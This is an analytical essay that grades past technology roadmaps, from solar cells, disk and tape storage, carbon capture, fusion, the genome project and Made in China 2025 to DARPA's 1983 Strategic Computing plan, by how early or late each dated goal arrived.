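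The change of cell also led firms to buy monocrystalline silicon wafers instead of multicrystalline ones. Manufacturers make multicrystalline wafers by letting molten silicon solidify into a block of many crystals, which is cheap but leaves defects. For monocrystalline wafers, they dip a seed crystal into the melt and slowly pull out one large crystal. PERC put extra hydrogen into the wafer, which repaired some defects but led to a new kind of degradation under light and heat that was worse in multicrystalline wafers. Meanwhile, diamond-wire saws and faster crystal growth made monocrystalline wafers cheaper.

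Forecasts of the multicrystalline share in 2022 ranged from 10 to 45%, depending on the edition. The roadmap's contributors still underestimated the speed of the switch when it was well under way. *Solar costs set to continue falling according to ITRPV roadmap* (pv magazine, 2020) reports that they expected the share to fall from 20% to 5% by 2030. The share was already below 5% in 2022, so a change they expected to take ten years took at most two, a slip ratio of no more than 0.2.

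Wafer makers switched from boron to gallium even faster, because the patents that had blocked gallium's use expired in 2020. A trace of either element makes the standard type of wafer conduct, but boron causes some loss of efficiency in sunlight and gallium doesn't. Gallium's share of these wafers rose from about 10% in 2019 to over 95% in 2021, with no other change to the cell. Patent expiry dates are public, so this jump was probably easier to foresee than the rise of PERC.

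When almost everyone switches within a few years, a small error in timing becomes a large error in market share. PERC gained about 15 percentage points a year between 2018 and 2021, so a forecast that had the curve's shape right but ran two years late would have been about 30 points too low.

### Designs that stayed small

Heterojunction cells have a crystalline silicon wafer between very thin films of another form of silicon, which reduces losses at both surfaces. They hold the efficiency record for cells with a single light-absorbing layer and have been on sale since 1997. Contributors to the 2015 edition predicted that they would have 15% of the market by 2023, according to pv magazine's *Predicting the solar future* (2024), but their share stayed under 5%.

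A heterojunction factory shares little with a PERC factory. The thin films need different machines, and the metal contacts have to form at about 200 °C, whereas older designs use well over 600 °C. In 2022, heterojunction equipment for a gigawatt of yearly production cost 360 million yuan, compared with 150 million for PERC. Heterojunction cells also use indium, which is scarce, and more silver than PERC cells.

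A rival design, the tunnel oxide passivated contact cell (TOPCon), offered much of the benefit with equipment that cost 190 million yuan. It places a very thin oxide layer and a layer of silicon between the wafer and the metal, and manufacturers can make it by adding steps to the PERC process. Finished panels of the two types were about equally efficient, so it was hard to justify paying nearly twice as much for the other design's equipment.

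The roadmap's contributors were wrong about n-type wafers for the same reason. Heterojunction cells normally use these wafers, which are made of silicon with phosphorus added to provide spare electrons. Contributors expected n-type wafers to spread along with heterojunction cells, and they pushed both forecasts back together, year after year. The n-type share stayed near 5% until 2018, then rose to about 17% in 2022 because TOPCon cells also use n-type wafers.

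By then the forecasts had become too slow. In the last editions that Vicari Stefani and colleagues examined, n-type cells were forecast to become the main product between 2026 and 2029. TOPCon overtook PERC in 2024, and by 2025 PERC's share had shrunk to about 14%. A grader who looked only at n-type wafers would find a forecast far too early in one edition and a few years too late in another.

Forecasts for tandem cells, which stack two light-absorbing materials to capture more of the spectrum, have slipped furthest. Some contributors expected them on the market as early as 2019. The 2023 edition put the start in 2025. The 2026 edition puts it "around 2027" in the summary and after 2028 in the chart of market shares. VDMA calls the start of mass production "extremely difficult to predict", but forecasts that tandem cells will have over 17% of the market in 2036. The leading tandem designs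 use perovskite, which still degrades faster outdoors than silicon.

These errors aren't independent. Market shares add up to 100%, so contributors who assigned too much share to heterojunction and tandem cells had less left for PERC. Counting each line as a separate miss would exaggerate how many mistakes they made.

### A Chinese roadmap with a better forecast

The China Photovoltaic Industry Association's first roadmap, published in 2016, forecast that by 2022 PERC and its variants would have a market share above 75% and the old aluminium design about 10%. Both forecasts were close to what happened. In 2017, contributors to the ITRPV expected PERC to reach only about 65%, and not until 2027.

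Vicari Stefani and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the choice of respondents may account for part of it. Europeans contributed more answers than any other group to nearly every ITRPV edition up to 2020, while Chinese firms were building most of the new factories. A firm that has already ordered machines for PERC knows something about 2022 production that an outside expert has to guess.

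One good forecast doesn't show that the Chinese method is better. The association's 2016 roadmap also correctly predicted that heterojunction would stay small, but its 2019 edition repeated the ITRPV's mistake by predicting that the technology would grow at a similar rate.

### Which lines were easiest to predict

Baliozian, Tepner and colleagues (2020), in *The International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics*, measured how quickly forecasts become less accurate with distance. They chose eight lines that appear in most editions from 2011 to 2020 and calculated each error as

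|projected value − actual value| / actual value × 100%

They averaged the errors at each horizon and fitted a straight line to the averages. The line's slope is how many percentage points the average error grows with each additional year.

| Line | Growth of error per year |
| --- | --- |
| Width of the fine silver lines on the front of a cell ("fingers") | 1.5% |
| Electrical resistance of the cell's top layer | 1.9% |
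| Cells printed per hour | 2.9% |
| Weight of a multicrystalline block | 3.1% |
| Thickness of a multicrystalline wafer | 4.9% |
| Losses inside the silicon | 5.7% |
| Silver per cell | 5.8% |
| Market share of cells cut in half | 8.1% |

A five-year forecast would therefore be off by about 7 or 8% for finger width and 40% for the share of half-cells, which manufacturers cut in two to reduce electrical losses. It makes sense that finger width is easier to forecast, because it falls as printing firms refine the same screens and pastes, and nobody has to abandon a factory. Market share depends on which of several designs many firms choose, and each firm's choice affects the prices the others face.

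Still, the contrast rests on a single market share, with forecasts that began only in 2015. Wafer thickness and silver per cell are also physical quantities, but their errors grew three to four times as fast as those for finger width. Other market shares would have had much larger errors than half-cells. The 2018 forecast for multicrystalline-type wafers in 2022 was 45%, but the actual share was 3%, an error of 1,400% by this formula after only four years. The formula divides by the actual value, so the error is very large when something is forecast to survive but nearly disappears.

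A forecast that is only slightly wrong about a value can be years wrong about the date. The 2020 edition projected that the fingers would narrow to 20 micrometres in 2030. Manufacturers reached that width in 2025, in half the predicted time, even though the finger-width forecast had been the most accurate of the eight.

Baliozian's co-authors included Markus Fischer, who chairs the roadmap's steering committee, and two VDMA staff, so the study was partly a self-assessment. Fischer told pv magazine that the roadmap is much more accurate two years ahead than ten. He also said that manufacturers were moving to TOPCon faster than contributors had predicted in 2022 and 2023, an error within that two-year range.

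### The disk roadmap of 2014

A hard disk stores each bit as a small magnetised patch, and engineers measure progress by areal density, the number of bits per square inch. Areal density grew by about 40% a year for decades, but growth fell below 10% around 2010. Very small patches can flip by themselves when they warm up, destroying the data. A material whose magnetisation is harder to flip prevents this, but the write head is then too weak to change the bits.

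Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) solves the problem with a laser that heats one spot for less than a nanosecond. The material briefly becomes easy to magnetise, and the bit is stable once the spot cools. The Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives* traces the principle to a 1954 patent application by RCA engineers. The disk maker Seagate began work on HAMR in the late 1990s and showed a prototype in 2012.

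In November 2014 the Advanced Storage Technology Consortium, a forum for joint research on disks, published a roadmap for the next decade. CDRinfo's *ASTC Says 100 TB HDDs Coming in 2025* (2014) reports that HAMR was to enter products by 2017 and raise density growth to 30% a year. Bit-patterned media, in which each bit has its own tiny island of magnetic material, would follow in about 2021. Together they would raise density from 0.86 to 10 terabits per square inch by 2025. The analyst Tom Coughlin, quoted in Computerworld, inferred the figure of 100 terabytes (TB) per drive from the tenfold rise in density; it wasn't in the roadmap itself.

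The first HAMR drives reached customers in 2023. In whole calendar years, the step took nine years instead of three, a slip ratio of 3. Seagate did not start shipping the drives in quantity until early 2025, according to *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, a long-running blog about digital storage. Measured to that date, the step took 11 years, a slip ratio of about 3.7.

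Bit-patterned media are still not on the market. Specialists surveyed at TMRC (2025), a conference on magnetic recording, remained pessimistic about them. Trantham (2026), of Seagate, lists them among research topics that still need a cheap manufacturing process. The roadmap allowed seven years for them, and at least twelve have passed, so the slip ratio is already above 1.7.

The best density on sale in 2025 was about 2.1 terabits per square inch. Disk makers had achieved 1.3 of a planned 3.5 doublings, a pace multiplier of 0.37. Density would reach 10 terabits per square inch in about 2036 if it grew 15% a year from there, or in about 2044 at its actual growth rate since 2012.

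Drive capacity grew more than density. Seagate began shipping 40 TB drives in early 2026, four times the 10 TB of the largest drives at the time of the roadmap, although density had grown only 2.5-fold. Manufacturers had fit more disks into each drive by filling it with helium. Customers care about capacity, so for them the shortfall was smaller than the density figures suggest, but 40 TB is still well short of 100 TB.

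Seagate's own dates also slipped. In 2018, the company planned a 48 TB drive for 2023 and thought 100 TB possible by 2025 or 2026, according to The Register's *Seagate HAMRs out a roadmap for future hard drive recording tech* (2018). *Seagate's Roadmap* (Shilov, 2021) gives the next plan, about 50 TB by 2026 and over 120 TB some time after 2030. Both plans put a drive of about 50 TB five years away. A later industry roadmap, described in Tom's Hardware's *60TB hard drives arriving in 2028 according to industry roadmap*, is less ambitious.

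### Flash and tape

In 2012 the IBM researchers Fontana, Decad and Hetzler predicted in *Technology Roadmap Comparisons for TAPE, HDD, and NAND Flash* that tape density would probably grow faster than the density of disks or flash memory, the chips in phones and solid-state drives. Bits on tape were large and had room to shrink, while flash cells were close to the smallest features that factories could print.

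They were right about disks and wrong about flash. Flash density grew by about a third each year from 2012 to 2024, roughly a 30-fold increase, while disk density grew 2.5-fold. Tape density grew about 13-fold from 2012 to 2023. Flash makers avoided the printing limit by stacking cells in layers and storing several bits in each. Density no longer depended on shrinking the cells, though the argument that they couldn't shrink much further may have been sound.

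Robert Fontana presented a fuller set of roadmaps in 2015. *Storage Technology Roadmaps* (2015), on DSHR's Blog, called the tape roadmap "very credible". That roadmap ended with LTO-10, the tenth generation of the standard tape cartridge, at 48 TB in about 2022. LTO-10 came out in 2025, ten years after the talk instead of seven, which is a slip ratio of about 1.4. Its first cartridges held 30 TB. IBM's more expensive enterprise cartridge had reached 50 TB in 2023, so the technology was closer to the plan than the standard product was. The same talk included a roadmap for optical discs that rose from 100 to 1,000 GB but gave no dates, so its timing can't be scored. The main optical archive format ended in 2023.

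Lauhoff and Shahidi (2025), in *Data Storage Trends*, compared the growth in product density since 2012 with the growth that current industry roadmaps assume. The last column below gives the pace multiplier if product density kept growing at its past rate.

| Medium | Products since 2012, per year | Current roadmaps, per year | Multiplier if past growth continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disk | 8% | 15% | 0.55 |
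| Flash | 33% | 43% | 0.80 |
| Tape | 27% | 28% | 0.97 |

These figures compare past growth with plans for future years, so they don't show how accurate the plans are. Disk makers have a reason to expect faster growth now that HAMR is in production. Lauhoff and Shahidi also work for IBM's tape business, which benefits from the comparison.

The 2025 figure behind tape's near-perfect match includes IBM's enterprise cartridge. A year later, *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) used LTO-10 as the end point, and growth since 2012 fell to 19%, which would lower the multiplier to 0.70.

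The tape industry had also cut its plan. Its roadmap for 2019 to 2029, summarised on a page from CERN, the European physics laboratory, assumed growth of 40% a year to 278 gigabits per square inch. That implied 37 gigabits per square inch in 2023, but the densest cartridge that year had 26.1 (Lantz, 2024, *Future of Tape*), which gives a pace multiplier of about 0.74. The next roadmap lowered the growth rate to 28%, so part of the agreement comes from planners adjusting to their own record.

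Even so, tape stayed much closer to its plans than disks did, probably because tape engineers were mostly using methods that had already worked elsewhere. The National Academies' *Future Data Storage Technologies* explains that tape makers deliberately follow disk density, using technology that disk makers have already paid for. Decad and Fontana (2019), in *Tape and the Cloud*, similarly expected several more generations of tape from "evolutionary development". HAMR had no such forerunner, and Seagate had to make a laser, a new material and a new head work together reliably in an affordable drive.

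A working demonstration can precede a product by more than a decade, so it is limited evidence of when the product will go on sale. IBM backed the plan for 278 gigabits by demonstrating 317 in the laboratory. But *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025), on DSHR's Blog, points out that researchers had demonstrated the density of recent tape products in 2006, and customers could not buy it until 2022. The disk density on sale in 2024 had taken about 12 years to get from demonstration to product. With another 16-year delay, a density that IBM demonstrated in the early 2020s would go on sale in the late 2030s, well after 2029.

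Tape can't keep following disks indefinitely, and the National Academies expect the slowdown in disks to limit tape as well. But disks in 2025 were about 100 times as dense as LTO-10 tape. If tape density grew 28% a year, it would take nearly two decades to reach that level.

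## Government programmes with dated goals

Companies wrote most of the roadmaps for chips, solar cells and disks and paid for most of the work. Governments also publish dated goals, usually for technologies that would advance slowly or not at all without public support. Those goals can also fail because the support never comes.

### Solar power and carbon capture at the same agency

In 2008 the G8 governments asked the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialised countries on energy, for roadmaps of clean energy technologies. The agency planned to cover 19 technologies. It published a roadmap for carbon capture and storage (separating carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power station or factory and burying it) in 2009 and one for solar panels in 2010. Both started from the same computer model of the cheapest mix of technologies that would halve energy emissions by 2050.

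In the IEA's *Technology Roadmap Solar photovoltaic energy*, world solar capacity rises to 210 gigawatts (GW) in 2020, 872 GW in 2030 and 3,155 GW in 2050. The agency asked readers to treat its dates as "indicative of relative urgency, rather than as absolutes", but also called the capacity figures a forecast. Capacity reached about 760 GW by the end of 2020, according to the IEA's photovoltaic research programme. The table below includes a goal from the revised roadmap of 2014.

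| Goal | Edition | Year due | Year reached | Slip ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 GW installed in one year | 2010 | 2020 | 2013 | 0.3 |
| 210 GW in total | 2010 | 2020 | 2015 | 0.5 |
| 872 GW in total | 2010 | 2030 | 2021 | 0.55 |
| 1,721 GW in total | 2014 | 2030 | 2024 | 0.63 |

The IEA's main error was to expect a sharp slowdown, an error also found in many projections of solar costs. The agency noted that capacity had been growing by about 40% a year, but assumed that yearly installations would grow by only 17% a year until 2020. Extending the 40% trend from the 14 GW in place in 2008 would have given 794 GW in 2020, within 5% of the outcome. But the same trend reaches about 23,000 GW in 2030, enough to generate more electricity than the world now uses, so growth had to slow at some point. A European plan that the agency cited was far too optimistic. It put capacity in Europe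 alone at 400 GW by 2020, more than twice the actual figure.

The IEA's *Technology Roadmap Solar Photovoltaic Energy* (2014) acknowledged that the 2020 goal would probably be met five years early. By 2013, large plants in Germany and China cost about $1,400 per kilowatt, already below the $1,800 that the first edition had set for 2020. Yet the agency's "conservative" estimate for 2020 was only a little over 400 GW. The top of its optimistic range, 515 GW, was about a third too low, even though 2020 was only six years away and the earlier error was known.

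The agency also misjudged which panels people would buy. In 2010 it expected ordinary silicon panels to fall from 85–90% of the market to about half by 2020, as thin films of other materials gained share. By 2013 thin films' share had shrunk from about 16% to 10%, because silicon had become so cheap that they could not compete.

The carbon-capture roadmap erred in the opposite direction. The IEA's *Technology Roadmap Carbon capture and storage* called for 18 projects by 2015, 100 by 2020, 850 by 2030 and 3,400 by 2050. The agency calculated these numbers by dividing the tonnes of carbon dioxide that had to be buried in its model among projects of typical size. The calculation was based on what the climate goal required and used no record of how fast such plants could be built. Only four complete commercial-scale projects existed at the time. Reaching 100 in 11 years required growth of 34%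 a year, while the solar roadmap implied about 25% a year for a technology already growing by 40%.

By 2020 there were 21 large carbon capture facilities, according to the IEA's *CCUS in Clean Energy Transitions* (2020). Together they could capture about 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, 13% of the planned 300 million. The plan had included 38 power stations, but only two of the 21 facilities were power stations. Ten others removed carbon dioxide from natural gas, which often has to be done anyway before the gas can be sold.

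The roadmap would have scored much better if judged in 2015. Six of the facilities on that list were running when it came out, and 14 were running by the end of 2015, close to the 18 planned. Measured in doublings from six, the pace multiplier was 0.77 in 2015 and 0.45 in 2020. Processor clock speeds had shown the same pattern. The roadmap planned most of the growth in facilities for later years, so the first milestone tested very little of it.

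The world may now have its 100 projects, depending on whose count is used. The Global CCS Institute's *Global Status of CCS 2026* (2026) lists 113 commercial projects in operation at the end of July 2026, up from 77 in the previous year's report (Global CCS Institute, 2025). Gabbatiss (2026), in *Q&A*, an overview for Carbon Brief, found 75 in the IEA's database in February. The Global CCS Institute changed its categories in 2020. Its new count gave 26 operating facilities that year, though their capacity was the same 40 million tonnes, according to IFRF's *Global CCS Institute publishes 2020 Global Status of CCS report*. The institute's wider list of operating and planned projects also includes pipelines and storage sites.

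By the institute's count, the goal of 100 projects took 17 years instead of 11, a slip ratio of about 1.5. But the roadmap assumed about 3 million tonnes a year per project, and the 113 projects average 0.6 million. Their total capacity is 68 million tonnes a year, less than a quarter of the 300 million planned for 2020. At the growth rate since 2020, capacity would reach 300 million in about 2043, a slip ratio of 3.1.

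### Why the capture plants did not come

The 2009 roadmap depended on investment that mostly did not arrive. The IEA wanted rich countries to spend $3.5 to 4 billion a year on demonstration projects until 2020, and estimated total investment in the plants over the decade at $130 billion. Companies and governments invested about $15 billion in large projects. Public grants made up $2.8 billion of that, less than one year of the support the agency had asked for. Investment therefore reached about 12% of the planned amount, and capacity reached 13%. The two percentages are close partly by coincidence, since a third of that capacity predated the roadmap, but the plan could hardly be expected to deliver on time with an eighth of the investment it called for.

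But more money on the same terms might not have helped much. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments offered over $8.5 billion to as many as 27 projects. According to the IEA's *Carbon capture in 2021* (2021), developers spent less than 30% of it, and only four of the projects operating in 2021 resulted directly from this funding. Many projects could not meet the spending deadlines in the stimulus programmes. FutureGen, an American project, had five years to spend up to $1 billion and needed almost four of them to get a permit to inject carbon dioxide. Britain abruptly withdrew its funding. Grants also covered construction but not the higher running costs of capturing the gas, which owners in most countries could release for free.

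The size of the plants probably mattered too. Wang, Akimoto and Nemet (2021) analysed 263 carbon-capture projects from 1995 to 2018 and found that each additional million tonnes of yearly capacity raised the risk of failure by nearly 50%. If that relationship holds across sizes, a 3-million-tonne project, the size the roadmap assumed, runs more than twice the risk of a 1-million-tonne project (1.5² is 2.25).

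Governments had backed a goal of launching 20 large carbon capture projects by 2010, but Eco-Business' *Global carbon capture plans lag climate target* (2010) reported that only five were operating, all of them older than the promise. The IEA's *Technology Roadmap Carbon capture and storage* (2013) then cut the goal for 2020 from 100 projects to "upwards of 30". The new goal matched the number of projects already in advanced planning, which made it look realistic, but meeting it required every one of them to open. *Explaining successful and failed investments in U.S. carbon capture and storage* puts the failure rate of proposed projects above 80%. Advanced projects presumably fail less often, but there were no grounds to assume that none would fail. The 21 facilities in 2020 fell short of the reduced goal as well.

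The two roadmaps also affected each other. The IEA raised its target for solar's share of world electricity in 2050 from 11% to 16%, partly because carbon capture was late and nuclear power had become more expensive. The emissions target was fixed, so when one technology fell short, others had to do more. A rising target in such a plan can therefore reflect setbacks in other technologies, and someone who reads it as a forecast may mistake it for optimism about the technology itself.

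### The SunShot price target

In February 2011 the US Department of Energy launched SunShot, a research and support programme to make unsubsidised solar power as cheap as conventional electricity by 2020. An earlier federal programme had set the same aim for 2015. For large plants, SunShot's goal was about $1 per watt of capacity, or 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in a place with average American sunshine, down from about 28 cents in 2010.

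The department announced in September 2017 that large plants had reached 6 cents, a slip ratio of about 0.7. The claim that SunShot met its goal three years early refers to this target, the one the department chose to announce. Home systems had fallen from about 52 cents to 16, but their target was roughly 10, and they still hadn't reached it in 2020. Concentrating solar plants, which use mirrors to heat a fluid and drive a turbine, also had a 6-cent target and were still at around 10 cents late in the decade.

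Cheaper panels explain part of the difference, because they helped large plants and home systems but not concentrating plants, which don't use them. Panel prices fell by a factor of five between 2008 and 2012, mainly because of better technology and large new factories, most of them in Asia. Most of the rest of a home system's price goes to sales visits, permits, inspections and labour, and these costs did not fall nearly as fast in the United States. According to the IEA, a home system in 2013 cost $4.90 per watt in the United States and $2.40 in Germany.

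SunShot's contribution is hard to isolate. It funded research and work on permits and finance, but the price of panels would have fallen without it. A government can meet a target early mainly because of what factories in other countries did. It could also have missed the same target for reasons outside its control.

### Fusion dates that depended on funding

In July 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, a plan for fusion power, which would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. The plan is unusual because it set out five levels of funding, each with its own schedule, rather than a single date for the first demonstration power plant.

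| Funding level | Demonstration plant |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 |
| Accelerated | 1993 |
| Aggressive (the reference case) | 1998 |
| Moderate | 2005 |
| Level effort | Perhaps never |

No demonstration plant exists in 2026, but Congress never funded any of the four schedules that ended in one. A 1980 law called for a demonstration plant by the turn of the century but didn't provide the money, and spending fell for most of the following two decades as oil became cheaper. People often cite the schedules as the classic failed forecast, along with the joke that fusion is always 30 years away, but only the last row's condition came close to being met, and that row's forecast has been right so far.

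A statement of the form "if we spend this much, we will have a plant by 1998" is untested when nobody spends the money, so it would be wrong to count it as a miss. It would also be wrong to conclude that fusion lacked only money, because some of the machines did get built. Planners intended the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton to produce about as much fusion power as the heating power put into it. It started up in 1982, and its best result, in 1994, was about a quarter of that. ITER, a much larger international reactor under construction in France, was due to start in 2016 under the agreement of 2006. Its managers now plan to begin research operations in 2034, a slip ratio of 2.8 for a project that governments did pay for. These shortfalls and delays suggest that the dates in the 1976 table were too early even for the budgets beside them, though they can't show by how much.

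The table also doesn't give the chance of each budget, which a forecast needs. Suppose a reader in 1976 had trusted every date and given the five budget levels, from highest to lowest, chances of 5%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 40%. That reader would have put the chance of a plant by 1998, the reference date, at 35%. The carbon-capture roadmap was worse in this respect, because it gave a single date for 100 projects and put the funding it depended on in separate recommendations.

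### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, of human DNA. It began in October 1990 with a planned length of 15 years and a budget of about $3 billion. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, which ran the American part, initially planned only the first five years in detail. They replaced that plan in 1993 because the work was ahead of schedule, and wrote another in 1998.

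The Human Genome Project announced a draft sequence in June 2000 and declared the work complete in April 2003, after 12.5 years. Its slip ratio is 0.83 against the original plan, and it was on time against the 1998 plan, which had moved the end date to 2003.

The intermediate milestones were less regular. The genetic map, a set of markers that shows roughly where things lie on each chromosome, arrived in 1994, a year early and more detailed than planned. The first plan set a goal of 50 cents per base for sequencing within five years, but the cost was still at about that level in 1998, a slip ratio of around 1.6. The cost then fell quickly, and by late 2002 the sequencing centres were below 9 cents, against a goal of 25 cents for 2003. Someone who extrapolated from the pace of sequencing costs in 1995 would have expected the project to finish late. This is the reverse of the error with carbon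 capture, where the early milestones looked better than the later ones.

Much of the acceleration came from new machines that ran many samples automatically and from a private competitor, neither of which appeared in the 1990 plan. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years. The public project responded by bringing its dates forward and concentrating its money on a few large centres.

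The definition of success also helped the project meet its goal. "Complete" meant at least 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome, at a stated accuracy, and the project delivered 99% of that part. About 8% of the whole genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the methods of the time could not assemble, remained unread until 2022. If "the complete human genome" is taken literally, the slip ratio is 2.1 instead of 0.83. The planners had good reasons for their definition and published it in advance, which is uncommon for roadmaps.

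### Made in China 2025

China's government published Made in China 2025 in May 2015. The plan named ten sectors, including chips, robots, aircraft, ships, railways and electric cars, and aimed for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials by 2025. A technical roadmap by advisers at the Chinese Academy of Engineering added hundreds of narrower targets, many of them for market share.

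Outside graders have reached different results because they counted different things. The *South China Morning Post* examined more than 260 targets in April 2024 and judged over 86% of them met. Bloomberg's analysts looked at 13 key technologies later that year and found China leading in five and catching up quickly in seven. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, whose members compete with the Chinese firms, gave a more mixed verdict in 2025, citing shortfalls in aircraft and advanced robots. A count of targets gives a small component the same weight as the whole chip industry, so the 86% figure may be accurate but is weak evidence of whether China achieved what its leaders wanted most.

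The differences between sectors are more informative. The roadmap called for Chinese brands to sell 3 million electric and plug-in hybrid cars a year by 2025. They passed that figure in 2022, a slip ratio of 0.7, and total sales of these cars in China were close to 13 million in 2024. Subsidies for buyers, limits on number plates for petrol cars in big cities and falling battery prices contributed. Ships and high-speed trains also did well, though China was already strong in both in 2015.

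China missed its 2025 goal for chips, usually stated as making 70% of the chips it uses. The research firm IC Insights put the share at about 17% in 2021, with less than half of that coming from Chinese-owned companies. Later estimates are higher but still far below 70%. In aircraft, the C919 was supposed to help Chinese airliners take about a tenth of the home market by 2025. It carried its first paying passengers in 2023, and only a few dozen were flying by the end of 2025. Its engines come from a French-American company.

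Publishing the targets of Made in China 2025 may have made some of them harder to reach. American officials cited the plan when they imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, and Chinese officials largely stopped using its name that year. The United States later restricted exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. These restrictions can't account for the whole gap in chips, since the domestic share was already far behind schedule before the broadest of them took effect in October 2022. Some readers of Made in China 2025 wanted it to fail, whereas everyone who read the semiconductor roadmap wanted the same result, which may have helped to bring about what the roadmap predicted.

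### Do the usual explanations fit?

A popular explanation for such results is that technologies made of many small, identical units improve quickly and arrive early, while large, one-off plants arrive late. A factory that makes millions of solar panels can correct a mistake within weeks, whereas the builder of a carbon capture plant or fusion reactor may wait a decade for the next attempt. A second explanation is that programmes meet their goals when they receive the funding. The table shows both explanations alongside the results.

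| Goal | Slip ratio | Many repeated units? | Expected support came? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar capacity of 210 GW | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 carbon-capture projects | At least 1.5 | No | No |
| SunShot, large plants | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| SunShot, home systems | Above 1 | Partly | Yes |
| Fusion demonstration plant | Condition not met | No | No |
| Human genome sequence | 0.83 | Yes | Yes |
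| Chinese electric cars | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese chips | Above 1 | Yes | Yes |

The first explanation fits solar panels, electric cars, carbon capture and fusion. It also fits the genome if the unit is not the whole project but the sequencing reaction, which laboratories repeated tens of millions of times. But it is easier to choose that unit once the result is known. Home solar systems are the smallest installations in the table, yet they did worse than the large plants because a factory cannot mass-produce sales and permits. Chips are the clearest exception. They are tiny and made in enormous numbers, but the goal failed because making them requires extremely complex machines that only a few foreign companies can build. Ships are large and expensive, yet China met its goals for them, perhaps because its yards build similar ships one after another. Repetition seems to matter more than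 size, and it has to occur at the step that limits progress.

Funding explains the results for fusion and carbon capture about as well as unit size does, and there is no way to separate the two explanations with these cases. Large plants need a government to commit funds for ten or 20 years, so they are also the most likely to lose that funding. Money alone is not enough, since Chinese chip makers had tens of billions of dollars in state support and still missed their goals.

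The table doesn't show where each date came from. The IEA worked backwards from an emissions limit to set the capture goal. It started from the same limit for solar, but then raised the goal to reflect recent sales. This difference may be why the agency, using one model and within a year, was far too optimistic about capture and far too pessimistic about solar. A general tendency towards optimism or caution can't explain both errors. The solar goal was at least connected to a record of growth, although the agency discounted that record too heavily.

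### Which programmes people remember

These six programmes illustrate how a dated goal comes to be missed or beaten, but not how often that happens. People remember the Human Genome Project because it succeeded and the 1976 fusion plan because fusion power still isn't available, while a modest programme that finished 20% late is unlikely to become famous. The IEA planned to cover 19 technologies, and the two compared here stand out because their results were extreme. Agencies also announce the goals they meet, as with SunShot's large plants, and let the others lapse quietly.

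The solar roadmap and SunShot both benefited from the same fall in panel prices, so their early results are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Three of the eight rows in the table would have been different if Chinese factories had expanded more slowly.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by collecting every case instead of selecting some, as Flyvbjerg tried to do for construction projects. *Explaining successful and failed investments in U.S. carbon capture and storage* covers all 39 American attempts with enough documentation to study. That sample still leaves out obscure projects with poor records, which probably failed more often than the rest. A comparable study of government roadmaps would grade the 2020 milestones for all of the IEA's technologies by a single rule and record the funding conditions next to the dates.

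## Earlier roadmaps for artificial intelligence and automation

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, published a ten-year plan to build intelligent machines. It is probably the earlier roadmap most similar to today's AI scenarios, because it set dates for several AI abilities and made them depend on one another. Japan had started a similar project the year before. Later plans covered self-driving cars and human-level AI.

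### DARPA's linked chart

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) arranges the work in layers. The bottom layer is faster chips, and the next is new computer designs, many of them parallel machines in which many processors work at once. These machines were to run programs for vision, speech and natural language, as well as expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. The top layer has one application for each military service: a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots and a battle-management system for the navy.

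The planners started with the vehicle they wanted, one that could cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, and worked out what each lower layer of technology had to supply. Scaling up from laboratory experiments, they estimated that navigation would take 6,500 rules, applied at a rate of 7,000 a second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Vision would take 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. Elsewhere the planners put the vehicle's vision at a trillion operations a second, at least ten times their other estimate.

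They also set dated goals for each ability. These are the ones for vision and speech:

| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | Recognise simple terrain and crude objects | 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise |
| 1988 | Match landmarks to a map in simple terrain | Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, after adapting to the speaker |
| 1989 | | 200 words from any speaker, in severe noise |
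| 1990 | Recognise landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | |
| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings | Sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, from any speaker |

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, observed that military and robotics roadmaps rarely describe their methods and often seem to rely on intuition for their milestones 5, 10 and 15 years out. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, used interviews and internal papers to reconstruct the method behind DARPA's plan. DARPA had commissioned their history but later withdrew the funding.

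Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted timelines to show Congress. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office and had conceived the programme, thought research was too unpredictable for a detailed schedule, but he gave in. He asked experts where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money, and told them to be ambitious without promising the impossible. Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable for the vehicle. He found their answers too conservative and "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and they and Kelly settled on a schedule that he still thought was too easy and they thought was too hard.

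So the vehicle's milestones were targets that a manager had negotiated upwards, and the experts who knew most about the problem didn't expect to meet them.

### The vehicle, year by year

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled box about the size of a delivery van. The planned speeds below come from the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). The results come from that report and from Roland and Shiman.

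| Year and terrain | Planned speed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985, road | Up to 10 km/h | About 3 km/h over 1 km in May; in November, passed a test that required 10 km/h on straight stretches |
| 1986, road | | 10 km/h over 4 km |
| 1987, road | | 14 km/h on average, 20 km/h at most |
| 1987, open country | Up to 5 km/h | 3.5 to 5 km/h, completing about 75% of its runs |
| 1989, open country | 10 km/h | Programme already cancelled |
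| 1990, road | 80 km/h | Programme already cancelled |

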